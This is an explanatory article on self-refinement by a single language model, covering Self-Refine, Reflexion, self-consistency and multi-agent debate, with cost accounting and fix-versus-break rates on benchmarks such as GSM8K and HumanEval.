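# Self-refinement by a single language model as a baseline for multi-agent systems

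## Background: model calls, agents and baselines

In self-refinement, a single language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, with no further training. A multi-agent system gives the same job to several model instances that exchange messages. Both methods use more computation than generating a single answer. Researchers often use self-refinement as a baseline to test whether a multi-agent system gains anything that one model could not gain by revising alone.

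### What happens in a model call

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The input text, called the prompt, can contain a question, instructions, worked examples or an earlier answer to improve. The model writes its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the output so far. A model call consists of one prompt and the output that follows it.

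Nothing carries over from one model call to the next unless the surrounding program puts it into the next prompt. When a model criticises its own draft, the program has pasted that draft into a new prompt. Likewise, an agent in a team receives another agent's message only when the program puts the text into its prompt.

A model's context window limits how long the prompt can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle at one time, and Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to a "working memory". Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, a teaching page, gives up to a million tokens for the company's current flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A school maths problem comes nowhere near that limit, but every draft, critique or message that goes into a prompt adds input tokens, which cost money.

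At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how the program picks among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and repeating the call gives more or less the same answer. At 0.7 or 1 it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so five calls with the same prompt can produce five different solutions. The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a small programming model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and only one had to work.

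A prompt can also change how much the model writes before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When prompted for only the answer, the model wrote 27. When the prompt included an example with its steps written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought, and prompting for them has since become standard practice.

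Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are trained to produce a long chain of thought without a special prompt. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as learning how much computation to use on a question, and notes that the chain can include steps of self-evaluation. The user may never see much of this text. A single call to a reasoning model can therefore already contain a draft, a doubt about it and a correction, so the amount of work done in "one call" can vary considerably.

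### Agents, debates and role pipelines

An agent is a model instance with its own prompt and its own record of what has happened so far, often with tools such as web search or code execution. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a model that reasons, a set of available actions, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. A single-agent system has one agent, and a multi-agent system has more than one. The paper classifies self-reflection as single-agent because one model instance still makes all the decisions.

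In a homogeneous team, all the agents run on the same underlying model, so they differ only in their prompts and the text each has seen. A heterogeneous team mixes different models, so its agents may also differ in their knowledge and typical mistakes.

Two forms of team are common. In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer the same question separately, then each receives the others' answers and writes an updated one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate it with a problem that asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent makes an algebra mistake and gets 225. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets the correct total, 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent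 changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong, while the second keeps its answer. After one more exchange, both answer 595. With more agents, a majority vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

The other form is the role pipeline, in which agents take turns at different jobs. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that imitates a software company. If a user asks for a small game, for example, a product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager hands out the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a QA engineer writes tests. The agents pass on structured documents and diagrams instead of chatting. The engineer also runs its code and uses the test results to debug it, with up to three retries. These results give the agents information about their work that two debaters exchanging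 opinions about gems do not have.

### Self-consistency: a vote over separate samples

A much simpler way to use extra calls is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called this self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program prompts the model for a chain of thought, samples *m* solutions at a temperature above zero, then discards the reasoning and counts the final answers.

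Suppose five samples on the treasure chest question are 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595. The vote returns 595, which appears three times. If the samples are instead 595, 225, 405, 560 and 595, only two of the five are right, but 595 still wins because the wrong answers all differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that voting can return the right answer even when the model reaches it only 30% of the time, if its errors are diverse. But if the question contains a trap that leads most samples to the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain.

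The gains were large on the models of the time. On a set of school maths problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% correct with one greedy chain of thought to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or letters, so using it on essays requires first defining what it means for two essays to agree.

No sample in the vote ever sees another. This makes self-consistency a natural control for debate, where the agents do see one another's answers.

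### Baselines and the cost of an answer

A baseline is the simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. If a debate among three agents scores 80% and the baseline scores 75%, the debate appears to add five percentage points, but how to interpret that gain depends on the baseline.

A single call to the same model is a tempting but poor baseline for a multi-agent team. The comparison does show whether the team beats the plainest use of the model, which is useful in practice. But the team differs from a single call in at least two ways: its members communicate, and it makes many more calls. A gain could come from either.

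| Method | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency with *N* samples | *N* | 5 samples: 5 |
| Self-refinement for *R* rounds | 1 + 2*R* | 3 rounds: 1 + 2×3 = 7 |
| Debate with *K* agents and *R* rounds of revision | *K* + *K*×*R* | 3 agents, 2 rounds: 3 + 3×2 = 9 |

Self-refinement takes one call for the draft and two for each round, one for the critique and one for the rewrite, as in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). If the model finds nothing to change in its first critique, the run can stop after two calls. In a debate, each agent reads the other answers and revises its own in a single call, so a round takes one call per agent. The final vote only requires counting the answers, so it adds no calls. A role pipeline needs at least one call per role and more for every retry, so no similar formula gives its total.

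Papers define a round of debate differently, which makes it easy to misread how many model calls a debate uses. The treasure-chest illustration labels the first, separate answers "Round 1". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, start counting after the first answers, so their three agents produce nine responses in two rounds. If the first answers counted as a round, they would produce six. Here a round of debate always means a round of revision.

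The choice of baseline can determine whether a multi-agent system appears to outperform a single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy call and the study also reported a baseline with repeated sampling. Against the sampled baseline, the advantage disappeared or reversed in 53 of them. An experiment on 23 small models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern. A nine-call debate beat a single agent by 6.6 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero when the single model answered nine times and a vote decided the final answer.

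Equal numbers of calls are still not equal costs, because calls differ in length. A debater's second prompt contains the other agents' answers, and an independent sample's prompt contains only the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent samples would use as many tokens as one debate, with input and output both counted:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of times each one answers (including the first answer), and *r* is the fraction of a single sample's tokens that are output. The formula assumes that each agent sees only the other agents' latest answers. If three agents answer three times each, and questions and answers are equally long, then *r* is ½ and the total is 9 + 12 × ½ = 15, so the nine-call debate uses as many tokens as fifteen single samples.

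Token use in self-refinement grows in the same way. In Self-Refine, each rewrite prompt repeats all the earlier drafts and critiques. If we ignore the surrounding instructions and assume that the question and every draft and critique are the same length, the seven calls of a three-round run use as many total tokens as 14.5 independent samples. The debate therefore makes about 30% more calls than the loop but uses nearly the same number of total tokens. A token budget, the number of tokens a method may use on one question, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the input.

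### Four recurring benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Four of them turn up throughout the research on self-refinement and teams:

- **GSM8K**: about 8,500 school maths word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- **MATH-500**: 500 harder, competition-style problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, held out for evaluation from the test set of a larger collection called MATH.
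- **HumanEval**: 164 hand-written Python programming problems from Chen and colleagues, marked by running unit tests, with 7.7 tests per problem on average.
- **MMLU**: 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary maths to law, where guessing scores 25%, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.

These tests are cheap to run and easy to mark, which helps explain their popularity, but they can show only a narrow range of the benefits of teamwork. GPT-4 already scored 95.5% on a sample of GSM8K in 2023, which leaves little for a critic or a second agent to fix. Kim and colleagues also class GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval as non-agentic, because a model can answer from the prompt alone, without exploring anything or reacting to what it finds. They point out that most evaluations of multi-agent systems have used such tests,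 and that the results may be a misleading guide to performance on web browsing or repairs in a large codebase.

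## The loop of drafting, criticising and revising

The standard form of self-refinement is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues modelled on the way people write. For example, someone who needs a file from a colleague might write "Send me the data ASAP", notice that it sounds rude, and rewrite it more politely. Self-Refine uses a single model to draft, criticise and revise, with a separate prompt for each step. Most earlier models that revised text had needed special training.

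### Revising models before Self-Refine

A model can learn to revise by training on revisions. *PEER* (2022) describes a model trained mainly on Wikipedia's edit histories. The model plans a change to a text, makes the edit, explains it, and repeats until the text needs no more changes.

Most tasks have no such record of edits, so Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) made their own in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*. A generator wrote several answers to each training question, and a scoring function rated them. For maths, each answer was a short Python program, which scored 1 if it printed the right number and 0 otherwise. They then paired worse answers with better ones to the same question, favouring pairs whose two answers were similar, and trained another model, the corrector, to turn the worse answer into the better one. One problem asks how many hours Jennifer spends grooming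 her two dogs over 30 days, at 20 minutes per dog per day. The generator's program multiplied the numbers and printed 1,200, which is the answer in minutes, and the corrector added a division by 60 to convert it to hours.

With GPT-Neo, an open 1.3-billion-parameter model, in both roles, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.57% to 21.26% after one correction. It reached 24.22% when the corrector rewrote only the wrong answers. The difference is about 3% of all questions, so rewriting everything made roughly a third of the correct answers wrong. The approach also needed a new scoring function and a new training run for each kind of task.

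In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one model on human examples of summarising, criticising and revising. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. Larger models improved their own summaries this way, but small ones did not. Revising from a critique beat asking for a better summary without one when the researchers sampled several critiques and picked a good one.

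Anthropic dropped the special training for revision at the end of that year. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model that already followed instructions and prompted it to criticise and rewrite its answers. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. A second prompt asks what is harmful about that answer, and the model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. A third prompt asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the plan. The researchers ran this loop four times on each request, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They used the revised answers to fine-tune a less harmful model, and did not use the loop to answer users.

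Small models produced less harmful answers when they wrote a critique before revising. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique, and the critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Evidently, a revision can improve an answer even when the critique is poor.

In March 2023 several groups used the prompted loop to improve answers directly. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, called their version RCI, for recursive criticism and improvement. Its prompts are very plain instructions, first to review the answer and find problems, then to improve the answer accordingly. In one problem, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, her brother earns twice as much, and their mother earns twice what the two of them earn together. The model gave the mother's $30,000 as the family total. It then criticised its answer,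 noting that the total should include everyone, and corrected it to $45,000.

RCI raised gpt-3.5-turbo's GSM8K score from 77.95% to 85.43%. But the program stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so it never revised a correct answer. Without the key, RCI scored the same as a single unrevised answer on four of the eight reasoning tests and lower on the other four.

### Three prompts and a stopping rule

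Self-Refine needs one model, *M*, and three prompts: *p*₁ for drafting, *p*₂ for criticising and *p*₃ for revising. If *x* is the input, *y*₀ the first draft, *f*₀ the first critique, and ‖ means "followed by", the method consists of three kinds of model call:

*y*₀ = *M*(*p*₁ ‖ *x*)

*f*ₜ = *M*(*p*₂ ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*₃ ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *f*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *f*ₜ)

The first line produces the draft. The second and third lines make up one round, and the program repeats them with *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

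Each prompt contains worked examples for the task. The drafting prompt pairs inputs with outputs, the criticising prompt adds a critique to each pair, and the revising prompt also adds the improved output. Madaan and colleagues note that the method gets no other supervision, but these examples can contain a good deal of instruction. In the dialogue task, the critique comes under headings such as how engaging the reply is and how well it shows an understanding of the user. If the drafting prompt shows only inputs and outputs, those criteria first appear in the criticising prompt. A single draft is then a weak baseline because the model wrote it with less instruction, as well as with fewer calls.

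In each round, the criticising call receives only the input and the latest draft, while the revising call receives the whole history of drafts and critiques. Madaan and colleagues keep this history so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. In their conference slides, they call the effect "contrastive generation", in which earlier drafts show the model what not to write. However, a wrong draft in the prompt can also lead the model to repeat the error.

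After each critique, the program can stop if it has reached a fixed number of rounds or if the critique indicates that the draft is good enough, for example with a high score. In the 2023 experiments the limit was four rounds. The program normally returns the last draft, without checking that each revision is better than the text it replaces. Inventing acronyms is a partial exception. A revised acronym can be easier to pronounce but fit its meaning less well, so the critique includes numerical scores for several qualities, which help in choosing among the drafts.

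### A worked example

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *N*. With its names changed for readability, the model's draft is this Python function:

```python
def add_up(last):
    total = 0
    for number in range(last + 1):
        total = total + number
    return total
```

The function is correct, but for *N* = 1,000,000 it goes through the loop about a million times. The program pastes it into the criticising prompt. The model's critique is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be better. The program then pastes the task, the draft and the critique into the revising prompt, and the model writes:

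```python
def sum_faster(n):
    return (n*(n+1))//2
```

For *N* = 100 both versions return 5,050. The second needs one addition, one multiplication and one division however large *N* is.

Madaan and colleagues wrote their example critiques to be "specific" and "actionable". A specific critique identifies the words or lines that need to change. An actionable one contains a concrete step that would probably improve the output, such as using a particular formula. "Improve the efficiency of the code" is neither, because it doesn't identify which lines to change or how to change them.

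A longer example is a program that finds the cheapest way to make up an amount from coins that each have a size and a price. The draft tries every combination with six nested loops. In its critique, the model identifies the loops as the cause of the slowness and recommends a more efficient method. The revised program builds a table of the best price for every smaller amount, and its running time grows with the amount multiplied by the number of coin types. In both programs, anyone who knows how slow nested loops can be could spot the fault without running the code. A mistaken step in plausible arithmetic is much harder to see.

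### The 2023 results

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that were among the strongest available. They compared each model's refined output with its output from a single call. Each cell in the table lists the single-call result first, then the Self-Refine result.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
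|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment | Pairwise preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Pairwise preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Pairwise preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Pairwise wins on concepts covered, if the sentence makes sense | 16.0 → 39.7 | 2.75 → 33.5 | 4.4 → 61.3 |
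| Making code readable | Share of variables with suitable names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | Share of problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The gains range from zero to 56.9 points, for GPT-4 on the sentences with many concepts. These figures come from the NeurIPS 2023 proceedings. An earlier preprint had different scores for the concepts task, and its largest gain was GPT-4's 49.2 points on dialogue.

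The concepts task suits the loop unusually well because a first attempt can easily leave out several of the 30 required concepts, and comparing a sentence with a list is easy. Maths suits it very poorly. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so the loop had almost no criticism to act on. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the maths gains exceeded five points. Refinement also helped on some other reasoning problems, including questions about dates.

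Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points. The 21 gains in the table average 21.1, but they are not all in the same unit. In the maths row, a point means one more correct answer per hundred problems. In the dialogue row, each model's two scores add up to 100, as the shares of a head-to-head vote do. GPT-4's 25.4 and 74.6 mean the judge preferred the refined reply about three times out of four. If refinement had made no difference, each side would have won about half the time. The sentiment scores add up to much less than 100, probably because many comparisons were ties. GPT-4's refined reviews won 36.2% of the time, its originals won 3.8%, and the other 60% had no winner.

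Averaged over the three models, the gain is 28.6 points on the four tasks scored by pairwise comparison, 6.8 points on making code faster and 0.1 points on maths. For someone who wants more correct answers, the gain will probably be closer to 6.8 or 0.1 points than to 20.

Pairwise scores also do not show which model writes best. GPT-4's single replies scored 25.4 on dialogue and ChatGPT's scored 40.1, but each model competed only with its own revisions, so the lower score means that GPT-4's drafts lost to its rewrites more often than ChatGPT's drafts lost to theirs. Madaan and colleagues take the low starting scores as a sign that refinement brings out abilities that a strong model does not show in one pass. That may be true, but these scores cannot establish it, because no one compared GPT-4's drafts with ChatGPT's.

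The results are also harder to interpret because GPT-4 replaced human judges in much of the evaluation. Its preferences correlated with human ones at 82% for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms, and people also made blind comparisons on a subset of the outputs for four of the tasks. When GPT-4 was also the model under test, it criticised a draft, revised it and then helped judge whether the revision was better. GPT-4 had the largest gain of the three models on all four pairwise tasks. It may have been the best critic, but revisions that matched GPT-4's preferences also had an advantage when GPT-4 was the judge.

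All three models are now several generations old, and the method has not reliably improved newer ones on hard reasoning. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and two sets of competition maths. Mean accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, but fell from 73% to 70% for the reasoning model o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1.

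### Which parts of the loop mattered

To find out how much the critique contributes, Madaan and colleagues weakened it and then removed it:

| Task and model | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The code row is the easiest to interpret because its scores are plain percentages. ChatGPT scored 23.9% with a single call. Revising without a critique added 0.9 points, revising with a generic critique added 2.1, and revising with a specific critique added 3.6. The critique accounts for most of the gain on this task, but the gain is small, and revising with a generic critique achieves over half of it.

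The sentiment score measures improvement over the original output, so the zero means only that the output did not improve. Without a critique, the model had no clear instruction about what to change, and it repeated its text or made unrelated edits. This helps to explain why Bai and colleagues found that large models could do without critiques. Even without a critique, their rewriting prompt told the model to remove harmful content.

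Extra rounds brought smaller gains on two of the three tasks. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs made faster rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one round, then to 27.9% and 28.8%. On the concepts task the score rose from 12.1 to 26.1, 39.6 and 46.1, so the second round added nearly as much as the first. A sentence may still lack ten concepts after one revision, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The sentiment score rose from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8, with little sign of slowing. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the models' unrefined outputs average only 8.0, and the two sets probably use different scales.

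A loop that produces several versions has several chances to produce a good one, so some of its gain could come from luck. To test this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four separate outputs without refinement and asked people to compare them with one refined output. People preferred the refined output to all four. This is evidence that, on tasks of taste, refinement does better than a few more attempts would. But the comparison did not equalise computation. Under the assumptions used earlier for three rounds, a full four-round run processes as many tokens (input plus output) as 21 independent samples. Later studies compared the two methods on equal budgets, mostly on questions with a definite answer.

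The method also depends on the model's abilities. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, could write first drafts but could not reliably critique them in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the critique, it often repeated its earlier output or made up a conversation instead of revising. The researchers suspected that training on chat transcripts had left it poor at following prompts made of worked examples, so the failure may be due more to this kind of training than to the model's size.

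When the stronger models failed, the critique was usually at fault. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from the maths and code-speed tasks, half of them successes and half failures. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The model revised badly after a good critique in only 6%, about two cases. In a third of the successes, the critique was partly wrong but the revision fixed the problem anyway. The sample is small, but, like the maths scores, it suggests that these models could usually make a correction when the critique was right.

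### Reflexion: retrying after a failure

Papers often mention Self-Refine together with Reflexion, another method from March 2023 (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Self-Refine criticises every draft, good or bad, while Reflexion starts a new attempt only after something has judged the last one a failure.

Reflexion divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor attempts the task, and the evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the record of it and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do next time. The program stores the note in a memory, usually limited to the last one to three notes, and the actor tries again with those notes in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the program runs out of tries. The actor and the self-reflection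 model are language models, and the evaluator can be a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule.

In one task, an agent in a simulated house has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first try, the agent searches the drawers, finds a mug on desk 1, walks away, and then tries to switch on the lamp from the wrong place, and the attempt fails. In its note, the agent recalls that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. On the second try, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. The program resets the house between tries, so the agent starts again with the advice in its note instead of editing a failed draft.

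Shinn and colleagues describe Self-Refine as effective but limited to tasks that require a single piece of text, and they list memory among Reflexion's additions. Self-Refine also keeps its old drafts and critiques within a run, but Reflexion's memory holds lessons from whole attempts, each of which can include dozens of actions. The two methods are more similar on programming tasks, where Reflexion's actor also receives its previous code and edits it.

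The meaning of Reflexion's results depends heavily on the evaluator. In the simulated house, the evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. When GPT-4 was also given the relevant passages, Reflexion raised its accuracy on 100 questions from 68% to 80%. As with RCI and its answer key, this set-up could not lower accuracy, because the model never reconsidered a correct answer.

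For programming, GPT-4 evaluated its own code by writing up to six unit tests per problem. This raised its score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, its score fell from 80% to 77%, largely because more faulty programs passed its tests. Of the programs that passed, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Passing the tests ended the loop, so these errors stayed in the final answers.

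Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and tested it on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with the full method. With the tests but without the written reflections, it still solved 60%. The tests caught errors, but the model's repairs did not solve any more problems. With the reflections but without the tests, which made the loop most like Self-Refine, the score dropped to 52%. The model could not detect when a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some working programs.

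## When a round helps: answers fixed against answers broken

A round of self-refinement can fix wrong answers and break correct ones, and the change in accuracy shows only the net effect. Whether a round will help depends on the share of wrong answers it fixes, the share of correct answers it breaks, and the share of first drafts that were correct.

### The accounting for one round

Let *A* be the share of first drafts that are correct. The fix rate, *f*, is the share of wrong drafts that the round makes correct, and the break rate, *b*, is the share of correct drafts that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the round is the correct drafts that survive plus the wrong drafts that the model fixes:

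*A*′ = *A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*f*

The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − *A*)*f* − *Ab*, and the round helps only if

*f*(1 − *A*) > *bA*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *A* gives *f* > *b* × *A*/(1 − *A*). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the last factor grows steeply with *A*. At 75% accuracy the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. A fix rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 95% will lose accuracy if it breaks more than one in 19 of its correct answers, even if it fixes every wrong one.

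Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, report the counts needed for a worked example. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a single PC. They used the first call to get a solution and the second to ask the model to check it for errors and give a final answer, combining critique and revision in one call.

| Benchmark | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct after the round |
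|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 156 of 164 (95.1%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 51 of 156 (32.7%) | 109 of 164 (66.5%) |
| GSM8K | 427 of 500 (85.4%) | 5 of 73 (6.8%) | 1 of 427 (0.2%) | 431 of 500 (86.2%) |

The fix rate was about seven times higher on HumanEval, yet accuracy collapsed there. Only eight programs were wrong before the round, while 156 worked and could be broken. The round fixed four programs, so accuracy would have risen only if it had broken three or fewer.

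On GSM8K the second call averaged only 39 tokens, so the model was mostly confirming its answers. It fixed five answers and broke one, but this net gain of four could easily be luck. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time.

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after a round, which isn't enough to work out the fix and break rates. In Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich calculates that the model could have broken eight answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all nine of its errors.

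### Measured fix and break rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models, using a form of revision that simply asked the question again. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B broke 8.3% of its correct answers and GPT-4 Turbo broke 3.2%, yet Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B fixed a larger share of its wrong answers (44.9% against 23.9%), but its lower starting accuracy also helped. With GPT-4 Turbo's two rates and a starting accuracy of 71%, the formula gives a gain of almost five points.

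*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open models, gives an even clearer case. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy, broke 19.1% of its correct answers and gained 25.5 points. The 70B model started at 89.3% and broke only 5.4% of its correct answers, but it lost 1.1 points because it had so few wrong answers to fix.

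That 17.4% is suspiciously low, given that the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in 2024. Zhang's set-up probably left the model little room to reason in its first answer. If so, a better first prompt would have produced much of the 25.5-point gain without any revision.

A low starting accuracy does not guarantee a gain. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark. The model fixed about 20% of its wrong answers but broke about 38% of its correct ones, and its accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. On SAT problems, which ask for values that make a logical formula true, the same model broke no correct answers and rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. None of the five models in the study broke more than a few correct SAT answers, possibly because a model can check an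 answer by substituting the values into the formula.

Stronger models may also have errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on a set of maths problems were calculation slips, against 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek fixed 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. This pattern did not hold in the 2024 measurements on GSM8K, where Llama3-70B started at 90.7% accuracy and fixed 48.1% of its errors, while DeepSeek-7B started at 61.2% and fixed 5.6%.

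The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had a Llama 3.2 model revise 357 of its own Python programs, all of which already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material that a Mistral model had written to help. The experiment could not measure whether the extra material helped with failing programs, but it shows that a message from a second agent can raise the break rate considerably. Fix and break rates therefore describe a whole set-up rather than a model alone.

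### Several rounds

If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at the level where fixes and breaks cancel out. Setting *f*(1 − *A*) equal to *bA* and solving for *A* gives

*A*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

Each round multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and *A*\* by 1 − *f* − *b*. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the accuracy the loop eventually reaches. A round helps only when the current accuracy is below *A*\*, and it hurts when the current accuracy is above *A*\*.

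For Llama3-8B, the 2024 rates give a limit of 84.4%, above its starting score of 71.0%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the limit is 88.2%, below the 93.6% it scored without revision, so more rounds would only lower its score further.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this model in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama3-8B artificial sets of first answers, ranging from all wrong to all correct. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, so self-correction made the all-correct set worse.

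They call the limit an upper bound, but it is one only if the loop's accuracy starts below it. If the break rate is zero, the limit is 100% for any fix rate above zero. The break rate is zero in loops like RCI, which stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Even random guessing on multiple-choice questions would eventually reach 100% with this stopping rule.

Constant rates are a strong assumption because some errors are much easier to fix than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. It has a 60% chance per round of fixing each of 50 of them and can never fix the other 50. On average, the first round fixes 30 answers, or 30%. Only 20 of the remaining 70 are fixable, so the second round fixes 12, or 17%. The third round fixes about 8% of what is left, so the fix rate falls quickly even though the model has not changed.

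Yang and colleagues checked their assumption on Llama3-8B and found both rates nearly constant. But each of their prompts contained only the latest answer. Self-Refine also puts the earlier drafts and critiques into the revising prompt, so the conditions change with every round.

Research on code gives evidence that errors differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on program repair with up to ten attempts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if all the first attempts had failed. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program all ten times.

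Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, report that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Some decline of this kind would happen even if every attempt fixed the same share of the remaining errors. If that share were half, for example, the third attempt would fix a quarter as many errors as the first.

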